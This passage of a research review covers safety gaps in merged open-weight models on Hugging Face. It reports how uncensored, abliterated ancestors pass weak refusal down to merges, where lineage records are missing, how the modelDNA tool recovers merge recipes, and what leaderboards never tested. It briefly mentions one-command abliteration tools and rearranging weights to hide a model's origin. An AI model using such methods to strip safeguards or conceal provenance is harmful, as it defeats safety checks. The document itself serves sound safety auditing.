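| Uncensored models and related repositories | 12,360 | 11,598 |
| Merges | 547 | 744 |

The second study's data end earlier but reach back to 2022, which may be one reason it found more merges. It also defines "uncensored" more broadly, to include any model that lacks adequate safeguards, even if nobody removed them. The most downloaded model on its list is Mistral-7B-v0.1, a pre-trained model that never had safety training. The third is Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, the weakly trained reference model from Ma and colleagues' experiments. Some of the 744 merges may therefore have no deliberately uncensored parent.

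The graph also omits any merge that was never added to it. More than 90% of the 17,104 models came from a search for 15 terms such as "uncensored" and "NSFW", so the method improved how candidates were sorted more than how they were found. Both totals are best read as rough minimums. If all of 10a Labs' 547 merges were among the 14,455 in the family network, they would make up 3.8% of those merges. The true share with an uncensored ancestor is probably higher, because neither study traced ordinary-looking merges back several generations.

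#### What the sampled merges did with harmful requests

Lin and colleagues also tested 12 randomly chosen models from each of four groups, defined by how the models were made, along with the models they were derived from. Each model received 55 harmful prompts. The table gives the percentage of answers that contained none of 227 common refusal phrases.

| How the uncensored model was made | Answered without refusing | Same figure for the models it came from |
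|---|---|---|
| Training or fine-tuning | 77.6 | 20.6 |
| Abliteration | 68.0 | 12.5 |
| Merging | 65.8 | 62.5 |
| Compression | 68.1 | 71.9 |

Fine-tuning and abliteration turned mostly refusing models into mostly compliant ones. The merges started from parents that already complied most of the time, and they behaved much like those parents. Konstanta-7B, for example, answered 58% of the prompts, while its two parents answered 85% and 47%. The sample had only 12 merges, all chosen because they seemed uncensored, so the results cannot be generalized to published merges. Compliance was also measured by counting refusal phrases, so evasive or meaningless answers counted as compliance. However, when language models rated the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5, the merges averaged about 4.

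An uncensored ancestor may matter little if it is distant. Averaging an uncensored model equally with a safe one, then averaging the result equally with another safe model, reduces the uncensored model's share to 25%. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, a 20% share of an abliterated parent weakened Qwen's refusals only slightly. But publishers may instead merge two models that descend from the same uncensored one, in which case its share does not fall.

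The supply of uncensored parents has grown quickly. According to 10a Labs, makers published about 89 original uncensored models a month in the 22 months before November 2025, when a tool called Heretic reduced abliteration to a single command. In the following four and a half months, they published about 338 a month. The merge counts by Lin and colleagues predate this increase.

### How lineage is recorded, and how often it is missing

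Publishers on Hugging Face can use the `base_model` metadata field to name the models a new model came from. The site displays the relationship as a tag, such as "finetune" or "merge". Wei and colleagues read these tags first. If a model had none, they looked for the same information in its configuration file and model card.

The field is optional, and nobody verifies what people enter. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that more than 60% of the models on the site document no parentage, a figure taken from the Model Atlas, the map of Hugging Face behind *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*. Similarly, only 750,495 of the 2.56 million records in Wei and colleagues' data, or 29%, had a usable link to a parent. Some of the rest are original models, so the share of derivatives with missing lineage must be lower than these figures. Hugging Face has asked volunteers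 to help fill the gaps.

*Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) examined 52,227 releases and found that about 71% had nothing in their name, tags or configuration file to show what kind of variant they were, such as a fine-tune or a quantized copy.

Leaving a parent out of the record is a bigger problem for a merge than for a fine-tune. A fine-tune has one parent, but Hammoud and colleagues tested a merge of seven models, and omitting one of them could hide the only unsafe parent. Research on lineage has also tended to set merges aside. Laufer and colleagues excluded them when comparing traits across generations, and kept only each merge's first-listed parent when measuring the depth of family trees. Some of those trees run to nearly 40 generations, so a parent could go undocumented at many points.

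### Recovering the recipe from the weights

If a publisher does not name a merge's parents, it may still be possible to identify them from the weights. Bin Adil and Aamir built modelDNA, a free program that compares a model with a library of 37 well-known base models. It reads 32 short stretches of 16,384 numbers from each large block of weights, always at the same positions, so that the numbers from any two models of the same shape can be compared directly. Checking a model with 7 billion weights takes about two minutes and a download of 100–300 megabytes, instead of roughly 15 gigabytes for the full model.

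The same samples can show how much of each parent went into a merge. Most merge methods compute a weighted sum of the parents' weights, at least approximately, and what holds for all the weights also holds for a sample of them. If *y* is the merge's sample and *x*₀, *x*₁, … are those of the reference model and the candidate parents, then

$$y\approx\sum_i\alpha_i x_i,\qquad \sum_i\alpha_i=1$$

and the task is to find the shares α. Solving this directly fails, because fine-tunes of one base model have almost identical weights and many different sets of shares fit nearly as well. Subtracting the reference model's sample from everything removes what the models have in common:

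$$y-x_0\approx\sum_{i\ge1}\alpha_i\,(x_i-x_0)$$

The differences on the right are samples of the parents' task vectors, which usually point in quite different directions. The program then chooses the shares that minimize the squared error.

For a small example, take a reference model with weights (10, 20) and two parents with task vectors (6, −1) and (2, 5). A merge of unknown recipe has weights (14.2, 20.9), so it differs from the reference model by (4.2, 0.9). The shares must satisfy

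$$6\alpha_1+2\alpha_2=4.2,\qquad -\alpha_1+5\alpha_2=0.9$$

which gives α₁ = 0.6 and α₂ = 0.3. The reference model's own share is the remaining 0.1. A real model supplies about half a million such equations for each type of weight block, and they don't agree exactly, so the program looks for the best fit.

#### How accurate it is

Bin Adil and Aamir tested the method on two merges with published recipes. In NeuralPipe-7B-slerp, the shares of the two parents vary from layer to layer. The recovered shares had a correlation of 0.999 with the published ones in the attention layers, with no error above 0.048, and a correlation of 0.970 in the other layers.

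Monarch-7B is a DARE-TIES merge of three models.

| Parent | Published share | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.36 | 0.371 |
| Second | 0.34 | 0.347 |
| Third | 0.30 | 0.291 |

The program estimated the parents' shares to within about 0.01 but did not classify Monarch-7B as a merge. It classifies a model as a merge only if a mixture of parents explains at least 30% of what the best single parent leaves unexplained, because an ordinary fine-tune can reach about 25% by chance. Monarch-7B reached 22%. DARE's random dropping had added noise, and two of the parents had nearly the same task vector.

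The method's most important limit, shown by a third test, is that the user has to supply the list of suspected parents. AlphaMonarch-7B is a descendant of Monarch-7B. When the list included Monarch-7B, the program gave Monarch-7B a share of 1.000. When the list included only earlier ancestors, it gave one grandparent a share of 0.44. The program again did not classify AlphaMonarch-7B as a merge, but a careless user could mistake the shares, which reflected distant ancestry, for a merge recipe.

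An unknown uncensored parent is hard to find because the program's automatic scan reports a probable merge only when the parents come from different model families, and most merges combine models from the same family. Someone who already suspects a particular abliterated model could add it to the list and estimate its share. Bin Adil and Aamir did not test such a case, and abliteration may change the weights so little that the model's share is difficult to measure. The method also rejects frankenmerges, whose layers no longer line up with those of their parents, and a publisher can hide a model's origin from most of the comparisons by rearranging the weights. The accuracy figures come from very few merges, all made openly.

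### What model cards say about safety

A card that lists every parent still may not mention whether anyone tested the merged model. Han and Takahashi reviewed the cards of derivatives as a first step in choosing models to test. They collected 2,688 fine-tunes and adapters of four base models with 1 to 2 billion weights and kept the 1,298 whose cards contained words related to fine-tuning or safety. They then used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to judge whether each card documented the model's task, training method, dataset and any safety-related aim or measure. They repeated the review for one model family with 8 billion weights and one with 27 billion.

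| Base models | Derivatives collected | Cards kept | Document the task | Document the dataset | Document safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four with 1–2 billion weights | 2,688 | 1,298 | 1,067 | 362 | 147 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3,353 | 2,322 | 1,878 | 815 | 324 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 132 | 114 | 101 | 57 | 12 |

Among the small models, 11% of the cards that passed the filter mentioned safety, or 5% of all the derivatives collected. These figures overstate how many publishers took care over safety, because the review counted a card as documenting safety even if the card reported that refusals had been removed. It recorded "yes" for an abliterated Llama, for example.

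A statement about safety also did not mean that the model was safe. Han and Takahashi tested some of these models on five collections of harmful requests and compared them with the instruction-tuned model from the same family. One Llama fine-tune, whose card described training on a content-safety dataset, scored 14 points worse than the instruction-tuned model. Another, with no safety note, scored 6 points better. Every model ran with an instruction to refuse unsafe requests in its system prompt, so the differences might be larger without that instruction.

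The review did not include merges, whose model cards may be better or worse. MergeKit's configuration file makes it easy to publish the exact recipe, as the makers of NeuralPipe and Monarch did. A recipe helps trace a merge's parents, but it contains no test results. Merges are often several generations down the family tree, and Laufer and colleagues found that documentation in general gets shorter further down, with a parent's card on average about twice as long as its child's.

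### Who has to test a merge

The publisher of a merge is in the best position to test it, since the developers of its parent models may not know it exists. Little seems to oblige the publisher to do so.

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models base the duties of someone who modifies a model on how much computing was used to train the modification. Merging involves no training, so on a plain reading a merge falls below any such threshold, however much its behavior changes. A regulator could also count the computing used to train the parents, but other people did that training, and it was not part of the modification.

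Training compute is a reasonable guide to how much new ability a modification adds, but a poor one to whether it removes refusals, because a small edit to existing weights can remove them.

According to Lin and colleagues, Hugging Face enforces its content policy mainly when users report a model and does not screen uploads for missing safeguards. Of the 11,598 uncensored models they counted, 1,916 (17%) carried the label "Not-For-All-Audiences", which warns visitors but leaves the model available. Neither they nor 10a Labs mentions any requirement to test a model's safety before publishing it.

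Removing a published model has limited effect. The account Triangle104 had published 936 compressed copies of uncensored models before its profile and models disappeared from Hugging Face. 10a Labs reports that downstream copies persist elsewhere. Lin and colleagues found a third of the uncensored models they studied on at least one of five other hosting platforms, where Hugging Face's rules don't apply.

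Licenses impose duties on people who publish merges. Google's Gemma license, for example, requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the agreement, which prohibits certain uses. A merge of several models may have to satisfy several licenses. The terms that Laufer and colleagues quote govern what people may do with a model but do not require anyone to measure whether it still refuses harmful requests. Publishers often ignore existing terms. In 15% of the parent–child pairs that Laufer and colleagues examined, the child had a different license, usually a more permissive one.

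In practice, whoever uses the merge has to test it. Han and Takahashi describe an organization that downloads a public model without its training history and must decide whether to deploy it, reject it or try to repair it. If the model is a merge with missing parents, the organization can test only the merge itself and can't compare it with its parents to find where a weakness came from.

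## What leaderboard records reveal about top-ranked merges

People looking for a model on Hugging Face often start from a leaderboard, which ranks models by their scores on a fixed set of tests. The best known was the site's own Open LLM Leaderboard. Hugging Face launched it in summer 2023, and by the following year it had evaluated more than 7,500 models and drawn over 2 million visitors, according to *Benchmarks 201*, Latent Space's interview with the leaderboard's lead maintainer. Hobbyists could submit their merges, and many reached the top.

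### What the leaderboard measured

The leaderboard had two versions, each using six benchmarks. The second replaced the first in mid-2024. According to Yu and colleagues, the first ranked models by their average score on all six.

| Version | Benchmark | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ARC | Science questions |
| 1 | HellaSwag | Choosing a sensible continuation of a text |
| 1 | MMLU | Knowledge across many subjects |
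| 1 | TruthfulQA | Preferring true answers to popular misconceptions |
| 1 | WinoGrande | Common sense in working out what a word refers to |
| 1 | GSM8K | Grade-school math problems |
| 2 | IFEval | Following instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit |
| 2 | BBH | Multistep reasoning and language understanding |
| 2 | MATH, level 5 | The hardest problems in a competition math collection |
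| 2 | GPQA | Graduate-level science questions |
| 2 | MuSR | Reasoning over long stories |
| 2 | MMLU-Pro | A harder version of MMLU |

None of the twelve benchmarks tests whether a model refuses harmful requests. TruthfulQA measures accuracy. One of its questions is why chameleons change color, and a model does well if it favors the true explanation over the popular one. The leaderboard used the multiple-choice version, so a model could not refuse. Even in the free-text version, correct instructions for making a weapon would be truthful. IFEval rewards doing what the user asks, so a model loses no points for never refusing.

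Safety was not among the criteria for the leaderboard's second version either. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* lists four: evaluation quality, reliable and fair metrics, a general absence of contamination, and skills that interest the community. Contamination means a model saw test questions during training, which inflates its score.

### How merges rose and why the leaderboard hid them

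Merges began to fill the top places on the leaderboard in late 2023, when hobbyists found that a SLERP merge of two good fine-tunes usually scored higher than either alone. In *Request for separate Leaderboard for Merged Models*, the user ajibawa-2023 complained that people put great effort into fine-tuning a model, and then someone else merges it with others and takes the top spot. Another user described publishers releasing versions 1, 2 and 3 within days of each other to gain a fraction of a point.

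Hugging Face's staff decided against a separate leaderboard for merges because some were of high quality. They introduced a "merge" tag that publishers could add to their model cards, so the leaderboard could show which models had it. The staff acknowledged that this voluntary tag relied on good faith.

Soon afterwards the leaderboard began hiding tagged merges by default. In *Disconcerting Perception Surrounding Invisible "Merge" Due to Open LLM Leaderboard Defaults*, gate369, whose own merges had reached first place several times, objected that this put merges in the same category as flagged and deleted models. A staff member replied that the root problem was lineage, because there were now "merges of merges of merges of deleted models". Nobody could tell what data had gone into such a model, so contamination could enter by accident. The staff had also noticed that high scores often did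 not carry over to actual use after a few rounds of merging and fine-tuning.

The leaderboard's definition of a merge included later fine-tunes of merges, which many publishers had not tagged as merges. In *Flagging models with incorrect tags*, the volunteer adamo1139 worked with the staff to find these models. An early list named 13, some of them several steps removed from the original merge. Users reported that SUS-Chat-34B, a direct fine-tune, and Mistral AI's official Mixtral Instruct had been flagged by mistake, and at that point the staff had no way to remove a mistaken flag.

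The leaderboard's default view hid models tagged as merges, which also gave publishers a reason to disclose less. adamo1139 suspected that some had responded by not properly explaining how they made their models. The staff required a model card of a minimum length and some metadata, but had found no good way to require more.

Unlabeled merges continued to appear in the second version of the leaderboard. In *merged models marked as non merged in the leaderboard*, fblgit reported models that were described as merges but not marked as merges when submitted. fblgit named Rombos-LLM-V2.5-Qwen-32b and claimed there were more in the top 50. Kearns (2025) reports in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that Hugging Face closed the second version to submissions on March 13, 2025, when it held 4,576 models.

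### What share of the entries were merges

The best available counts come from Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025), in *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, who tried to predict a model's scores from those of its relatives. They classified models from the second version by reading the tags on their cards and, where available, their merge configuration files. Adding up the groups they used for training and testing gives these totals:

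| Sample | Models | Merges | Fine-tunes | Original models or unknown lineage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descendants of Qwen2.5-7B | 143 | 81 (57%) | 62 (43%) | 0 |
| Broad sample of the leaderboard | 2,934 | 827 (28%) | 966 (33%) | 1,141 (39%) |

The 57% figure is probably too high for the leaderboard as a whole. The Qwen sample includes only models with usable lineage records, and MergeKit writes such a record automatically. The sample also covers only one model family, which is popular and small enough for hobbyists to merge easily.

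The 28% figure could be too high or too low. Tamura and colleagues chose models with at least partial lineage information, which may favor merges, but an undeclared merge would fall into the last column or count as a fine-tune. Even if none of the leaderboard's other entries were merges, merges would still make up 18% of it (827 of 4,576). Merges make up only about 2% of the family network that Wei, Kang and colleagues built from Hugging Face's records, so they were far more common on the leaderboard than on the site in general.

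These shares cover models of every rank. None of the studies described here counts the merges in the top 20 or top 100, or checks their cards for safety results. The results table that Hugging Face published lists each model's average score and whether its publisher declared it a merge. A researcher could sort the table by average score, remove duplicates, select the declared merges in those top ranks, and read each one's card for a test of refusal.

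The count would still need some manual checking. Two entries, T-VisStar-7B-v0.1 and T-VisStar-v0.1, have identical scores on all six benchmarks, so they are probably the same model. Both have "true" in the "Merged" column, but the "Type" column lists one as a chat model and the other as a domain-specific fine-tune. The base model column gives each entry's own name instead of its parents' names, and the table has no column for safety.

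### How a suspected flaw spread from Marcoroni-7B-v3

One well-documented case of benchmark contamination shows how an undisclosed property can spread through merges, though nobody involved tested whether the models refused harmful requests.

Marcoroni-7B-v3 scored highly, and many people used it as a parent in merges. The user rishiraj traced it to a merge called MetaMath-Cybertron-Starling in *The Unintended Consequences of Model Merging in the AI Landscape*. One parent of that merge was una-cybertron-7b-v2. The leaderboard team had already flagged the next version of una-cybertron for contamination, and the two versions shared a dataset. Other users suspected that Marcoroni had been trained on GSM8K questions.

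The suspicion was never confirmed. Marcoroni's makers removed it from Hugging Face, and the staff did not usually flag models that had already been deleted. Its descendants remained. Of the 13 untagged models on adamo1139's list, five traced back to Marcoroni. One line of descent ran as follows:

1. Marcoroni-7B-v3 and another model, itself a merge, became the parents of Marcoro14-7B-slerp.
2. The company Argilla published its own version, distilabeled-Marcoro14-7B-slerp.
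3. That version became a parent of Beagle14-7B.
4. Two popular models, NeuralBeagle14-7B and Turdus, derived from Beagle14-7B.
5. Yu and colleagues, the researchers behind DARE, merged those two into supermario_v1, which they published with their paper.

If steps 1 and 3 had used equal shares, Marcoroni would have made up a quarter of Beagle14-7B, and step 5 would have reduced that share only slightly.

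Maxime Labonne, who made several of these merges, wrote in the same discussion that he was embarrassed to have unknowingly spread contaminated models. He thought the leaderboard should flag all of them, including his own, and had begun building new merges from cleaner parents. The maker of una-cybertron disagreed. He argued that a few leaked math questions could not explain higher scores on other benchmarks such as ARC, and that the models really had improved. Labonne agreed that GSM8K and TruthfulQA were poor benchmarks and that the merges seemed to perform better than uncontaminated models.

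Weak refusal could pass down the same chain, but the leaderboard would not encourage its spread in the same way. Contamination spread partly because it raises a model's score, which makes other people more likely to choose that model as a parent. Weak refusal doesn't directly affect the score, so it lacks this advantage but is also harder to notice. People became suspicious of Marcoroni and its relatives partly because their scores looked too high, whereas losing refusal would not have made a model's score look wrong.

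#### Evidence that top scores were inflated

A statistical test supports the general suspicion about top-ranked models, though it was not run on Marcoroni. *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) compares each model's score on a benchmark with its score on similar questions, using about 20 models from established developers to estimate how the two scores normally relate. In the paper's illustration, a model that scores 60% on the similar questions should score 37% on the original benchmark, which is harder. If it scores 72%, the unexplained excess is 35 points.

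The test was applied to the leaderboard's three highest-ranked models with 7 billion weights on May 4, 2024. On new questions written to resemble GSM8K's, all three did worse than their GSM8K scores predicted, with an estimated excess of about 9 points in those scores. When the comparison used a different benchmark for the same skill, the excess was over 10 points on GSM8K, HellaSwag and ARC. This comparison is weaker evidence because two benchmarks for the same skill can differ in other ways.

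Dekoninck and colleagues suggest that selection could have caused the excess. The leaderboard ranked thousands of models, so those with lucky scores would be more likely to rank near the top, and people who merge models often choose their settings by benchmark score. The three top models may also have inherited most of the excess if they descend from Mistral-7B-v0.1, as many merges of this size do. That model had an excess of 8 points on GSM8K in the same study.

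### Automatic merging of the top 20

Labonne also built Automerger, a program that merged top-ranked models automatically. kosti's *A brief analysis of automerger data, feat. SLERP and DARE-TIES LLM merging* explains that it picked two models at random from the leaderboard's top 20, then merged them using either SLERP (40% probability) or DARE-TIES (60%). Every merge by a given method used the same settings.

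kosti analyzed 110 of these merges, 61 made with SLERP and 49 with DARE-TIES. The most common base model, used 14 times, was StrangeMerges_32-7B-slerp, which its name identifies as a merge. Experiment26-7B, used ten times, was one of the three models with inflated scores in the ConStat study. A second leaderboard scored the results on four groups of benchmarks: GPT4All, BigBench, AGIEval and TruthfulQA. Like those on the main leaderboard, they measure knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness, so the process included no check on refusal at any stage.

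Random pairing can spread a weakness quickly. If five of the top 20 models refused poorly, 45% of random pairs would contain at least one of them. Nobody has measured how many of the 20 actually did.

Repeated merging also produced diminishing gains. Hu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Model Kinship for Merging Large Language Models*, studied the family tree of YamshadowExperiment28-7B, one of the leaderboard's top-ranked merges. They calculated each merge's gain as its average score minus the mean of its parents' average scores. Gains were large in the early generations and then leveled off. By then the best models were very similar to one another, which Hu and colleagues compare to inbreeding.

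A small experiment that started from three Mistral models and repeatedly merged the highest-scoring results showed the same pattern. The best average score rose from 66.3 to 68.7 by the second generation, then slipped to 68.6 in the third. Adding a less closely related model raised it to 69.1.

The community chose high-scoring parents, merged them and chose again from the results, much like the accuracy-only search by Hammoud and colleagues, which produced merges less safe than any of their parents. That search adjusted merge coefficients directly, while the community chose among finished models, so the leaderboard may not have had the same effect. Testing refusal along a family tree such as Yamshadow's could show whether it did, but Hu and colleagues scored models only on the leaderboard's benchmarks.

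### A large study of merges from public models

*A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) resembles hobbyist merging more closely than most laboratory studies do. The study used four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with 3 to 8 billion weights, and 12 public fine-tunes of each base model, whose purposes varied and sometimes conflicted. The researchers merged random groups of 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 fine-tunes, with 15 groups of each size, and then all 12 together. They compared six merging methods on the same groups.

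Only task arithmetic, the oldest and simplest method, reliably beat both the base model and the individual fine-tunes, and its average gain was generally below 1%. TIES and Model Stock mostly stayed close to the base model. This suggests that hobbyists cannot expect much improvement from combining arbitrary public models. The makers of many leaderboard merges, however, had tried many combinations and submitted the ones that scored well.

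The study did not measure safety. Its 16 benchmarks, which include ARC, HellaSwag, MMLU, TruthfulQA and tests of medical knowledge and physical common sense, contain no harmful requests. No experiment described so far has measured how safety changes as the number of public parents grows from 2 to 12, but testing refusal on the same merges would show this. Hitit and colleagues have published their code, so other researchers could rebuild the merges. They would need to add each model's chat template, the formatting that separates the user's words from the model's, because the original tests did not use one.

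### Leaderboards that test refusal or willingness

A model with no results from one safety test may have been run on another. *Hugging Face introduces leaderboards to evaluate model performance and trustworthiness*, a news article from DeepLearning.AI, describes two other Hugging Face leaderboards that accepted open models from users. The Enterprise Scenarios Leaderboard, from the evaluation company Patronus, included tests for toxic answers and leaks of confidential information, and the other leaderboard was dedicated to safety. Publishers could therefore have submitted a merge for safety testing, but they had to do so separately, and a good result would not have improved its rank on the main leaderboard.

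Some hobbyists treat refusal as a fault. DontPlanToEnd's *UGI-Leaderboard* (Uncensored General Intelligence) gives models higher scores partly for being more willing to answer. This score is useful evidence about a merge, because a very willing model probably refuses few harmful requests. But it can't replace a safety test, because a model may discuss controversial subjects yet refuse to help with a crime, and the score may not distinguish between these two kinds of willingness.

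No single leaderboard replaced the old one after it closed in March 2025. The day after submissions closed, the user burtenshaw recommended several specialized leaderboards. Chatbot Arena ranks chat models by people's votes, OpenVLM covers models that process images, RewardBench covers models that judge other models' answers, and GAIA covers agents. Unlike the old leaderboard, none of these scores whatever open model a hobbyist submits. One commenter complained that independent developers had nowhere left to compare their models. Hugging Face's evaluation team now encourages other people to build leaderboards and explains how, according to *OpenEvals*. Whether a new merge is tested for safety therefore depends on which leaderboards, if any, its publisher chooses.

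### How often the safety of top-ranked merges was unknown

The answer depends on what "unknown" means.

| Claim about a top-ranked merge | Share for which it is true | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The Open LLM Leaderboard did not test its refusals | All | Neither version had a test of refusal |
| Nobody tested its refusals | Unknown | No study has searched model cards and other leaderboards for all the top merges |
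| It often answers harmful requests | Unknown | No study has tested a representative sample |

The first row applies to every model on the leaderboard, merged or not. However, large developers usually did some safety testing on their own chat models, while a merge has new weights that the developers of its parent models never examined.

For the second row, Han and Takahashi's review of model cards suggests that published safety results were probably rare, although it did not cover merges. Someone may also have run a safety test without reporting the result on the model card.

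The third row is the hardest to fill in because researchers have tested few published merges, and those were not typical. There is some reason to expect poor results from the first version's top 7B merges, since many descend from Mistral-7B, whose instruction-tuned version was weak at refusing in Ma and colleagues' experiments. This is an inference from ancestry, however, and many of these merges had further training that could have strengthened or weakened their refusals.
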